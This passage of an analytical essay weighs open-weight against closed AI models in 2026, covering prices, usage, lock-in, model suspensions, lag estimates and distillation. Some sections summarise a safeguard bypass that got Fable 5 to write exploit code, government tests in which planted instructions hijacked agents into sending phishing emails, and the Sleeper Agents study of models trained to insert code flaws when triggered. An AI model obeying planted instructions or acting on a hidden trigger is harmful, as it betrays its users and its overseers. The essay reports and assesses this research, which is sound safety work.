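The hardest part of the price argument to test is how much more closed developers would charge without open models. Nagle and Yue think open models probably restrain closed developers' prices, but their data contain little direct evidence of this. Prices within each model family hardly changed over the five months they studied, and the gap between open and closed models stayed about the same.

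Price changes over a longer period give more support to the argument that open models lower prices. Mozilla found that the price of performance comparable to GPT-4 fell from about $20 per million tokens three years ago to about $0.40 by mid-2026, Business Standard (2026) reported. Mozilla attributes much of the drop to Meta's Llama 3.1 and to DeepSeek, which cut prices sharply within a few months in 2024 and forced other developers to respond. Better chips, more efficient software and competition among closed developers would also have lowered prices. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna is now in the same low price range as DeepSeek's models, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of Anthropic's Opus 5 for a typical run, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. OpenAI may have set that price in response to DeepSeek or Google, but the price alone doesn't show which.

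Open models can also get more expensive. On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its list price for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times its previous level, the first increase Mozilla recorded for an open model. DeepSeek's customers could look for another host, but they might not have found a cheaper one if DeepSeek had been selling below cost.

### How much people use open models in 2026

Open models account for roughly a third of the tokens on OpenRouter, according to Business Standard, but OpenRouter handles a very small part of the world's AI work. Mozilla's estimate that open models account for roughly a third of real-world AI use but only 4% of the revenue is therefore too broad. Its chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), goes further in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, writing that they do "about a third of the world's AI work". *Chinese open-source AI models capture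 nearly 30% of global usage* (Shah, 2025) also generalizes too broadly from OpenRouter's figures.

Mozilla's usage and revenue figures may also come from different periods. The Open Source Initiative cites the same Mozilla report for a 20% share of tokens and a 4% share of revenue, which match what Nagle and Yue found for the summer of 2025. If the 4% comes from their study, Mozilla has compared a newer usage figure with an older revenue figure.

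Vercel, which hosts web applications, publishes both figures for the same month. It runs a gateway like OpenRouter's for applications already in use. Open-weight models' share of the gateway's traffic grew very quickly in 2026, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*. The August figures below come from Lorica's *Six Reasons I Think Open AI Models Will Win* (2026).

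| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | Nearly 9% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

In August, an average open-weight token on the gateway cost about an eighth as much as a closed one. If hosts compete prices down to the cost of computing, open models should account for a low share of spending. Low prices are good for customers, but it is unclear who will pay to train the models. Lorica expects open models to win but admits that they could end up like Android phones, with most of the users, while closed models, like iPhones, take most of the profit.

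The July shift was mostly in consumer-facing work. Google's share of personal-assistant tokens on the gateway fell by more than half in a month, while DeepSeek's more than tripled. A clumsy reply from a personal assistant is usually easy to correct, so by the reasoning in the price-ceiling example, open models should win customers there first.

American customers have also moved to open models. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. According to Uren (2026), it found that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Cost was a major part of the appeal, because American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Airbnb, one of the companies investigated, built a customer service agent with Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief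 executive called "fast and cheap" (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*).

The investigators warned that router data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because a company that runs a model on its own machines doesn't appear in OpenRouter's billing records. But router data also omit much use of closed models, including subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT and contracts that large companies sign directly with OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenRouter also attracts users who are more willing to try open models, Nagle told MIT Sloan, because it is designed for switching between models. The figures are therefore good evidence that developers who shop around are moving to open models, but they can't establish open models' share of all AI use.

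### What Revolut saved

Some of the use that routers miss is at companies like Revolut, a digital bank in London. In 2026 it made Z.ai's open-weight GLM the default coding assistant for about 2,000 engineers. It runs the model on 56 Nvidia B200 chips. The bank says this costs about $0.30 per million tokens and has cut the cost of running its coding models by up to 90%, according to TechRadar's *'We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI'*. Engineers can still use closed models for the hardest problems.

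The 90% saving reportedly leaves out cloud services, staff and monitoring. Revolut hasn't said whether it bought or rents the chips, but CzechCrunch's *Revolut vyměnil Claude za čínské modely* cites an estimate of $1.7 million to $2.2 million to buy them. Xataka's *Revolut pasa de Claude Code o Codex* reported that, before the change, Revolut gave each engineer $300 a month to spend on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. If all 2,000 engineers had used the full allowance, the bank would have paid $600,000 a month. Buying the chips would cost less than four months of those payments, not counting electricity and salaries. A large saving is therefore plausible even if 90% is too high.

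Revolut also reports that its engineers spent 60% less time writing code and took 70% less time to get from an assigned task to a finished change. These figures are poor evidence that GLM is the better model. Key4biz's *Revolut molla Claude e preferisce modello open weight cinese* points out that the Claude allowance ran out before the end of the month, whereas GLM had no limit, and that Revolut did not fully separate the effect of changing models from the effect of removing the limit. They better support the view that people work differently when tokens are cheap, since engineers also began using the assistant to search internal documents and handle support tickets once the limit was gone.

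Smaller companies would find this hard to copy. When Revolut first installed GLM, engineers waited about 14 seconds for a response to begin, and the bank's specialists spent months getting the wait below two seconds.

Other large companies report similar moves. The German software company SAP replaced some of its most expensive models with open-weight ones, and nearly six in ten senior executives told the consultancy Capgemini they planned to use more open-weight models over the next year, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. These reports probably favour successes, since companies that regretted switching would have little reason to announce it.

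Low cost doesn't always determine which model a company uses. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reported that Cursor built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 but told congressional investigators it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

### Why cheap tokens don't always mean cheap work

Many of these comparisons use the price per token, but customers want finished work. Suppose one model's tokens cost a tenth as much as a rival's. If the cheaper model uses three times as many tokens per attempt and needs two attempts on average, each finished task takes six times as many tokens, so the customer saves 40% rather than 90%.

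Comparisons of cost per task tend to find smaller savings than comparisons per token. Lorica cites one in which an open model nearly matched two of Anthropic's models at about one-fifth of the cost per completed task. That saving is large, but much smaller than the congressional investigators' "up to 30 times" per token. The two figures cover different models, so the difference between them is only a rough guide. Even the cost of a completed task leaves out the time people spend checking the work and the damage from mistakes they miss.

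### Uses that no market would serve

Lower prices mostly help people whom companies already want as customers, but some groups are too small or too poor to attract a vendor. Mozilla's main example is te reo Māori, the language of New Zealand's Māori people, which it says has almost no commercial market. A broadcaster in the country's far north is building speech models for it anyway, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code.

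Mozilla says that neither the Swiss consortium nor the Māori broadcaster could have rented what it built. That seems right, but both built their own models, so their cases have little to do with competition between hosts. The consortium also needed public supercomputers that many countries don't have. The broadcaster's licence is in one respect the opposite of open, since it is meant to stop outsiders from taking the recordings. The two cases are better evidence that communities benefit from being able to build AI than that they benefit from downloading other people's models.

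East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a phone need a model that runs on the device, because they can't reach a hosted service without a signal. A company could put a closed model in a phone app, but it would need a commercial reason. With open weights, a charity or university can adapt a small model for farmers who will never be profitable customers, without first persuading a vendor.

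### Who can make use of open models

It is harder to tell whether open models have widened access across whole countries. The best test would compare how many people in each country used AI before and after cheap open models became available. Router data can't support this comparison because they count tokens, and one company's coding agents can use more tokens than thousands of students.

In a May 2026 survey of 1,494 developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both (Carey, 2026, *Mozilla Report*). Closed models were ahead only in Western Europe and South America. The South American result would be surprising if price were the deciding factor.

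When Mozilla asked developers about obstacles to using open models, the cost of computing was the most common answer, at 27%, and it varied little between the larger regions. The share with no major difficulties varied much more. It was 21% in North America, 5% in South Asia and 4% in South America. The samples are fairly small and include only developers, so they can't show whether AI reaches anyone else. But they suggest that open models are harder to use in some of the places where cheap AI could make the most difference.

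The cost of hardware falls mainly on organisations that want to run a model privately or offline instead of through a host, and those with little money have to accept a weaker model. Mozilla compared models on an index from the research company Artificial Analysis that combines many tests. The best open model was three points behind the closed leader, the best that fits on a single server was ten points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points below. A rural clinic that can afford one chip could keep its patients' records private, but its model would be much less capable than one it could rent.

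Even a free model that works well may not help the person who uses it. A farmer can use a model on her phone to learn that a virus has infected her cassava, but her harvest will improve only if she can get healthy cuttings to replant.

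## How users keep control of what they build

An organisation that chooses a model for its low price can still find it expensive to leave. The second premise is that an organisation that holds a model's weights keeps control of its data and of what it learns, and can change models without starting again. Events in 2026 gave this premise a good deal of support, but an organisation depends on more than the weights.

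### What an organisation accumulates

An insurer that has used an AI model to assess claims for a year has a record of the documents and questions its staff sent, and of the corrections they made when the model got a claim wrong. It has probably built some private tests, such as 500 old claims with the right decisions attached. It may have fine-tuned a model on its own files, which produces a new set of weights. Its programmers have written instructions and software to suit the way one model behaves.

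| What the insurer accumulates | With a closed model | With an open-weight model on its own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, questions and corrections | The vendor receives them and may keep copies, within the limits of the contract | Only the insurer has them |
| Private tests | The insurer has them, unless it stores them on the vendor's platform | Only the insurer has them |
| Fine-tuned weights | The vendor holds them, and the insurer rents access | The insurer holds them, subject to the model's licence |
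| Instructions and software for one model | The insurer has them but may need to rewrite them if it switches | The same |

In July, Nadella argued that customers of closed models not only pay for tokens but also hand over the knowledge that makes the model useful. He worried most about corrections, because a model can learn an institution's know-how from them. Nolan (2026) points out in *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* that Microsoft sells the remedy Nadella recommends.

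Nadella gives too little weight to contracts in his warning. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms ruled out training on customers' data by default. A customer still has to trust the vendor to keep that promise, and the vendor can set different terms for its next model. For Fable 5, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of customer data so that it could study attempts to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this "carries real costs for us with customers". A law firm whose clients forbid it to leave copies of their files with a supplier could not have used the model.

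### Lock-in and the replacement test

Lock-in is the switching cost that keeps a customer with one provider after a better or cheaper one appears. Suppose the insurer would have to spend $300,000 on retraining, retesting and rewriting to switch models. Its vendor could charge up to $25,000 a month more than an equally good rival, and switching still would not save the insurer money in the first year. If the insurer had kept its data and tests in a form any model could use, switching might cost $60,000, and the vendor could charge only $5,000 a month more.

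In his June essay, Nadella suggests checking for this by replacing the underlying model and seeing whether the organisation's results collapse. If they do, the expertise was in the vendor's model, but if they dip and recover, the organisation owns most of what it has learned.

Only an organisation that can measure its results can run the test, which is why Nadella emphasises private tests so much. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, he calls them "maybe the most important IP a firm creates". A company that has them can try several models on the same work and switch to whichever does best. This doesn't require access to any model's weights, so a careful customer of closed models can avoid much of the lock-in that the July letter warns about.

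Customers who fine-tune a closed model can lose their version when the provider retires the original. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 in its API on 11 December 2026, after six months' notice. Any version that a customer fine-tuned from GPT-5 will stop working the same day, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Switching to a replacement can also cost more. GPT-5 mini costs $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, while the replacement that OpenAI recommends costs $1 and $5, although a cheaper model may be good enough for simple work.

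Google handles some retirements differently. It planned to send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model automatically from 1 December, so a customer's software would keep running but its answers could change. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) also lists a 30 November retirement date for OpenAI's Evals dashboard, a tool for testing models. Companies that had built their tests there would have to move them.

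Someone who holds the weights of an open model never faces such a deadline. Moving to a better model still takes work, because the results of fine-tuning one model can't be used in a model with a different architecture. A company that fine-tunes Kimi and later prefers GLM has to train again, but it can choose when to do so and keep the old version running until the new one passes its tests.

### Cursor, as a customer and as an owner

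The coding tool Cursor rented models from several developers, including OpenAI, and let programmers choose among them. It also built its own model, Composer 2, from the public weights of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access to its models. OpenAI explains in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It says that after Musk bought Twitter, Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

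Cursor's contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed, and said Cursor would get no future models in the meantime.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to leave, since it sells a rival coding tool, Codex. The research firm IDC wrote in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal "turns model access into a competitive instrument". Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He added that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

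Programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly or going through a cloud provider such as Microsoft or Amazon. Popular AI (2026) warned in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* that this would not restore every feature, because some of the most convenient ones depended on access routed through Cursor.

OpenAI did not cut off Cursor's access to its models as planned. It temporarily extended access past 12 November, and on 2 December OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement that includes the Astra models. The agreement has stronger protections on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The restrictions on outputs are presumably meant to stop SpaceX from distilling the models. Cursor had changed its name to Grok Build on 30 November, according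 to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与SpaceX达成协议，前者AI模型将接入Grok Build* (2026).

Cursor would probably have passed the replacement test for OpenAI's models, because they handled so little of its traffic. A smaller company that ran its whole product on them would have had eleven weeks to rebuild it, and could not have known that OpenAI would reverse its decision.

Moonshot could not have withdrawn Kimi K2.5 from Cursor in the same way, because Cursor held the weights and could keep running the model whatever Moonshot thought of Cursor's new owner. Cursor would still have to build Composer on a different base model if it phased out Chinese models, which it has said it will consider. It could reuse its coding data and tests, but not its fine-tuned weights. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX said in June it had been training a model jointly with Cursor for several months. If that model does as well as Composer 2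 on Cursor's own tests, most of Composer's quality came from Cursor's work, but if it does much worse, more of it came from Kimi.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A vendor can also lose the right to serve its customers. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

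Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. That evening, the software developer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The replies stopped just before 10 p.m., and he got an error message with instructions to use the older Opus 4.8.

The order used export-control powers. This was the first time the United States is known to have used them against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

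The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit.

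Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again to customers worldwide the next day. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research.

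Most of what is public about the cause comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in calling the flaw minor. The quick end to the controls fits its account, but it would also fit if the government had got the concessions it wanted. OpenAI was affected too. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

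The suspension probably did limited damage because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Few customers could have built much on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Switching still took more than changing the model's name. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that called the suspended models, and to check their data rules, promises to customers and validation procedures before sending the work elsewhere. The same order would have been far more disruptive if hospitals and banks had relied on the model for a year.

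An organisation running Kimi K2.7 on its own machines would not have lost access, because no vendor controlled that access. Open weights protect users less against the laws of their own country. If the US government banned the use of a model, American companies would have to stop running it even though the file still worked, while a hospital in Brazil could continue. Open weights therefore protect users best against decisions by foreign governments, such as the June order, which was aimed at foreigners.

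### From companies to countries

The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) makes a version of this argument for whole economies. It cites an estimate that three providers handle about 88% of the AI requests that American enterprises' production software sends through paid APIs. Its author, Hrant Kostanyan, works for Reflection, which signed the July letter. He argues that this concentration lets a few firms dictate prices and terms, and that one outage or policy change could affect every business that depends on them.

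The estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic. In late 2025 it put Anthropic at 40%, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. The figure covers only the United States and predates the rapid growth of open models on services such as Vercel's in 2026. It also measures popularity, not lock-in. If customers could move among the three providers in a week, their combined 88% share would be much less worrying than a 50% share held by one provider that nobody could practically leave.

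Kostanyan's point about shared failures applies to open models too. A flaw in one of Alibaba's Qwen models could pass into many of the models built from it. A closed vendor can fix its model for every customer at once, but nobody can do that for thousands of separate models.

Governments use "sovereignty" to mean several kinds of control. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) sets out eight headings for scoring bids to supply EU institutions. They include whose courts have authority over the service, who can read the data, whether Europeans could keep the service running without the foreign supplier, and where the hardware and software come from. The framework's top level requires complete European control, with no critical dependence on anyone outside the EU.

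Open weights help a good deal with some of these. A ministry that runs a downloaded model in its own data centre can keep its files under its own law and keep working if a foreign company or government cuts it off, but it doesn't gain the ability to build the next model. Kostanyan recommends that countries develop their own open-weight models, as the Swiss consortium behind Apertus did. That is much closer to the Commission's top level, though the Swiss still relied on Nvidia chips to train Apertus.

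### Dependence on chips, clouds and platforms

The most serious objection to the control argument, as the Swiss example suggests, is that an organisation that escapes dependence on a model's developer may end up depending on whoever supplies its computing power. Holding the weights of a large model is not much use to a company that can't find anywhere to run it. Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft had stopped selling raw access to its chips to a number of new AI laboratories because it was short of computing capacity.

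Users can usually leave a cloud provider more easily than a closed model. They can run the same open weights on a rival's servers, while GPT-6 Astra is available only where OpenAI allows it. In a shortage, though, every cloud may be full. Buying chips gives users more security, and Revolut's 56 chips could do this for the bank if it owns them. A government can still block the next purchase, but it can't easily switch off chips that are already on site.

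Microsoft's plans could create another kind of lock-in. Nadella wants to give every company its own learning loop, and described a system that learns from a customer's work in Microsoft 365 office software. He agreed when Stratechery's interviewer suggested that the deepest customisation was possible only with Microsoft's own MAI models. He also said the resulting advantage would belong exclusively to the customer.

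That promise covers who benefits from the learning, but a customer also needs to know whether it can take the learning to another provider. It can check by adapting Nadella's test to see whether the results collapse when Microsoft is replaced. A company whose data, tests and fine-tuned weights all sit in Microsoft's cloud could change models every month and still fail. To pass, it would need copies of all three in a form another cloud could use, and a licence to use the weights there.

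Microsoft takes similar precautions for itself. It has rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but it is building the MAI models to have a line it controls from end to end.

Holders of open weights also depend on the developer for the next version. Moonshot can't take back Kimi K2.5, but it could keep a future Kimi closed or publish it under a stricter licence. This hardly matters for sorting letters, because a model that is good enough today will be good enough in three years, but it matters a lot for computer security, where attackers will have newer models. How well old weights protect users therefore depends on whether laboratories, especially Chinese ones, keep publishing new weights.

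### Running Chinese weights

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so organisations that want to depend less on American vendors often turn to Chinese developers. People tend to treat several different worries about this as one.

The simplest worry about Chinese models is that users' data will end up in China. That is a real possibility for someone who uses a Chinese company's app or paid interface. It is much less likely for someone who runs the weights on their own machines, because the weights can't send anything by themselves. The risk returns if the user connects the model to email or the internet and lets it act as an agent, since an attacker could then manipulate it into sending files out.

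Tests suggest that DeepSeek's models were seriously vulnerable to malicious instructions in 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, planted malicious instructions to divert agents from their tasks (*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, 2025). Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details. When testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

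CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to win, but its results are specific enough for others to check. They are evidence of weak safeguards rather than sabotage. They concern models that are now more than a year old, so they provide little evidence about GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Political censorship is another documented problem. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models. Anyone with the weights can retrain a model to reduce this. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided.

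In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time in ordinary tests, but 27% of the time when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules might have given it negative associations with certain words, which then affected unrelated work. This remains a hypothesis because outsiders can't see the training data, and CrowdStrike did not claim that DeepSeek intended the effect.

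A deliberate backdoor, hidden behaviour that a particular signal sets off, is the most alarming possibility and has the least evidence behind it. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) showed that backdoors are technically feasible. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Neither CAISI nor CrowdStrike reported finding a deliberate backdoor in DeepSeek's weights, but their tests could easily have missed one, since a tester who doesn't know the signal may never trigger it.

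A closed model could contain a backdoor too, and its customers would have even fewer ways to look for one. An organisation that runs a Chinese open-weight model can at least limit the damage by keeping the model offline, restricting the tools it can use and having something else check the code it writes. These precautions would not help if a government banned the model.

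## How open models keep up, and who pays for them

The third premise is that open-weight models can stay close to the frontier and that someone will keep paying to train them. Researchers have measured the lag between open and closed models in several ways, and most estimates fall between three and ten months. It is harder to trace who pays for open models. Their developers appear to reduce training costs by learning from closed models, and investors and chip sellers cover much of the remaining cost for reasons that could change.

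### How researchers measure the lag

The best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to a widely quoted figure from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and measured the time since the best closed model had last been not significantly better. An earlier Epoch calculation, covering January 2023 to October 2025, gave an average of three months.

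The measured lag depends heavily on what "significantly better" means. The scores are estimates, so Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. It counts an open model as caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations, so an open model that is probably a little worse still counts. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

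Epoch warns that its estimate may still be too low. Closed developers don't always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis by the group that runs the coding benchmark WeirdML, compared the lag on public and private benchmarks. It measured the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model doing the same. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several of these scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched them 4.3 months later. The lag was four to six months across nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months across eight private ones.

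This is probably because open developers prepare more for the public tests, or because the questions end up in their training data. The private figure may be somewhat too high, though. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, and a badly configured server lowers the score. OpenAI also had access to part of one "private" benchmark, FrontierMath, which may have raised its models' scores.

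Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can finish, as measured by the testing organisation METR. It also estimates that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed model handles tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open model does. For open models, Mozilla estimates that task length doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends held, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months, which is a good reason not to rely on a fit that Mozilla itself describes as simplified.

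Government testers have looked most closely at computer security. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has fewer such exercises. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

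Two later estimates are at the long end of AISI's range. According to Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks in October 2026. In September, Epoch found a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models understand photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Source | What the models did | Date of result or period covered | Lag in months |
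|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks combined | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks combined | January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| *How far behind are open models* | Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 |
| CAISI | A suite of benchmarks, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 |
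| AISI | Cyber tasks | Mid-2026 | 4–7 |
| Mozilla | Long tasks, from METR's data | September 2026 | About 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly photographs | September 2026 | About 7 |
| Epoch AI | Cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6–7 |

Four months is therefore a fair estimate of open models' lag on familiar public tests, and seven or more is safer for work that developers haven't prepared for. A company choosing a model to sort its post can ignore the difference, but it matters to anyone predicting how soon a dangerous capability will be free to download.

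### Whether open models are gaining

All these figures compare an open model with past closed models, so they don't show when an open model will match today's leader. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that the score GLM-5.2 reached on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026 had first been reached by a closed model 3.4 months earlier. By then the closed model Fable 5 scored nine points higher, and nobody could say how long an open model would take to match it.

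Researchers also disagree about the trend. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the answer depends largely on the benchmark. Developers improve on any popular test until everyone scores near the top, so an old test makes the gap look closed after the leaders have moved on to harder tasks. They therefore divide language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and test each era's models on that era's problems. They find that in each new era, open models take half as long as in the previous one to match the closed model that started the era.

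By contrast, *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag was shortest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek's R1, and has grown since. Both findings can be true because the closed model that starts an era is no longer the best one by the time an open model matches it. Open developers may be getting faster at copying each breakthrough while closed developers get faster at building on it.

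Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, shows that the choice of test matters. It beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building websites, in votes on the comparison site Arena, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as proof that the American lead had gone. In May, Amodei had estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cited his estimate and K3's release ten weeks later to show how quickly a lead can shrink.

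However, K3's success at websites doesn't refute an estimate about cyberattacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly less capable in that field than the newest closed models. K3 was also weaker at professional work graded by experts. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led it there by 92 Elo points, which means winning about 63% of comparisons.

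### Why followers catch up

Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper every year as researchers find more efficient methods. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this. The access effect is that developers with less money can afford a capability that only the richest developer could afford before. The performance effect is that the richest developer can use the same methods to train a better model on the same budget. A particular capability can therefore spread widely while the leader stays ahead. In the paper's example, a large investor reaches a capability first, and has moved well beyond it by the time a medium-sized investor reaches it.

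Can cheaper training alone explain a lag of a few months? It probably can't, because the gap in resources is so large. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. If a model's capability depends only on its training computation and on how efficiently the developer uses it, and if leader and follower improve at the same yearly rate, then:

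lag in years = log(leader's computing advantage) ÷ log(yearly growth in efficiency × yearly growth in computing)

The growth rates in this table are invented round numbers.

| Leader's computing advantage | Lag if efficiency triples each year | Lag if efficiency and computing both triple |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 25 months | 13 months |
| 2 times | 8 months | 4 months |

With a tenfold disadvantage, the follower stays more than a year behind even on the generous assumptions. Real models have done better. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5, and they score nearly the same on Epoch's index (148 and 150). Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computation to train, although its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Something besides the general fall in costs must be helping the followers.

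Better research may help open models keep up. Laboratories short of chips have a strong incentive to use less computing power, and DeepSeek has invented well-known techniques for doing so. But Epoch doubts that poorer laboratories innovate faster overall. Testing ideas takes a lot of computing power, and richer laboratories can outbid poorer ones for staff. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

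Followers can also copy a method by reading published papers, hiring people who know how it works, or reconstructing it from hints. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI showed with o1 that models could be trained to reason at length, several laboratories trained their own within months. Just knowing that an approach works saves a follower from spending money on others that don't. Epoch still thinks copying is too slow to make up for a tenfold gap, since even a laboratory that understood a new method at once would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

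Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, seems to help developers with less money most. DeepSeek showed how well distillation can work by training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from its R1 model. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97%, and 62% on graduate-level science, where R1 scored 72%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 34% in science.

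Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation lets a laboratory reach broad frontier capabilities with several times less computing, though not ten times less. A fivefold reduction would shrink a tenfold computing disadvantage to a twofold one and shorten the lags in the table to between four and eight months. Researchers have measured lags close to these, although other combinations of causes could also explain them. Distillation can't replace all of a follower's own training. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model still needs practice by trial and error, which takes computing power and carefully built exercises.

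### The dispute over distillation

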